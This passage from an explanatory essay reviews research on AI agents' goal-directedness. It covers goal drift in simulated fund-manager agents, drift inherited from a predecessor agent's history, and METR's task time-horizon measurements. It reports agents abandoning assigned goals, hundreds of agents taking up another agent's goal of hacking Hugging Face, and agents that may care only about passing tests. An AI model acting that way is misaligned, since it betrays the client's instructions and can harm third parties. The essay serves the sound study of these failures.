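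Taking fewer measurements can be efficient. If three blocks measure 6, 9 and 10 cm, another reading is unlikely to change which two belong in the tower. But most models did worse than their measuring ability allowed, so they stopped too early for the goal they had been given. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained them to finish promptly, in which case the shortfall partly reflects a trade-off between quality and effort. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

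Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell, so a model that puts in less effort on one task will probably do so on another, at least when both tasks involve blocks. The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* held to its goal when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, but goal-like cues unrelated to the task affected its behaviour.

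### Drifting away from a goal

A model might start with the right goal and drift from it during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 quarters, the models received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no orders to switch. They scored drift as the fall in the share of money going to stocks that served the assigned goal, compared with runs without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

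When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A prompt that called the goal the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. This is consistent with the agent being helpful but unsure what its employer wanted, and treating the emails as evidence. The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as by describing what pension funds needed. The goal "do what the client wants" might therefore predict these trades better than "maximise profit".

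In a harder test, the models were told to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size, then to switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages the models had received but replaced the models' own past replies with meaningless strings. Drift grew with the number of these strings, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. This evidence is tentative because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But if the models were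 copying the pattern, uncertainty about the client's wishes can't be the whole explanation, because meaningless strings aren't evidence of what the client wants.

Newer models resist pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), using an explicit prompt and models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 quarters, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift.

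The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its assigned goal, and showed them its full record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they ran the fund themselves, also drifted. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer version that included a change of goals, only GPT-5.1 did so.

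In that longer version, most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Suppose a fund has $90 million in low-emission stocks and receives $10 million a quarter. Even if the agent puts all the new money into profitable stocks, low-emission stocks still make up 47% of the fund after ten quarters. An observer would conclude from the purchases alone that the agent cared only about profit, but from the holdings alone that it cared about emissions nearly as much.

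Menon and colleagues also had models seek profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to say the goal was to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. In nearly every run, a model followed one goal or the other completely. A simple utility function would therefore have predicted most of these trades, but an observer would have needed the agent's history as well as its current instructions to choose the right function.

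An agent's history can include messages from other agents. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent. Predictions of their behavior based on their operators' instructions would have been badly wrong.

### A week's work

Simulated fund managers make much the same kind of decision every quarter, but agents now do long jobs with many different parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures these jobs by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the human expert.

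Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

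The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. Each doubling also doesn't add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

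Everyday work is also messier than METR's software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Still, serious goal drift must be fairly rare on week-long tasks that an agent can often complete. Suppose the agent has the same small chance of going irretrievably wrong in each hour's worth of a 40-hour task. To succeed half the time, it must keep that chance to about 1.7%, which covers every irretrievable error, including losing sight of the goal.

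METR's older results also suggest that many failures on long tasks aren't random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those, variance would account for only a sixth of its squared error. The tasks it always failed were probably beyond its abilities, so its consistent failure on them isn't evidence that it had a wrong goal.

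Long tasks often provide feedback that corrects an agent's mistakes. A coding agent that misunderstands its job may later find a failing test that puts it right, so its success depends partly on the test. Agents get less of this help when the answer can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models may have lacked judgement rather than a steady goal, and the ratings can't show which.

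Even a perfect record on long tasks would leave most of an agent's utility function unknown. An agent that cares about good work and one that cares only about passing tests may both deliver a booking system that passes all 200 of a client's tests. Their behavior may differ only when the client asks for a change that would make the system safer but cause it to fail three tests.
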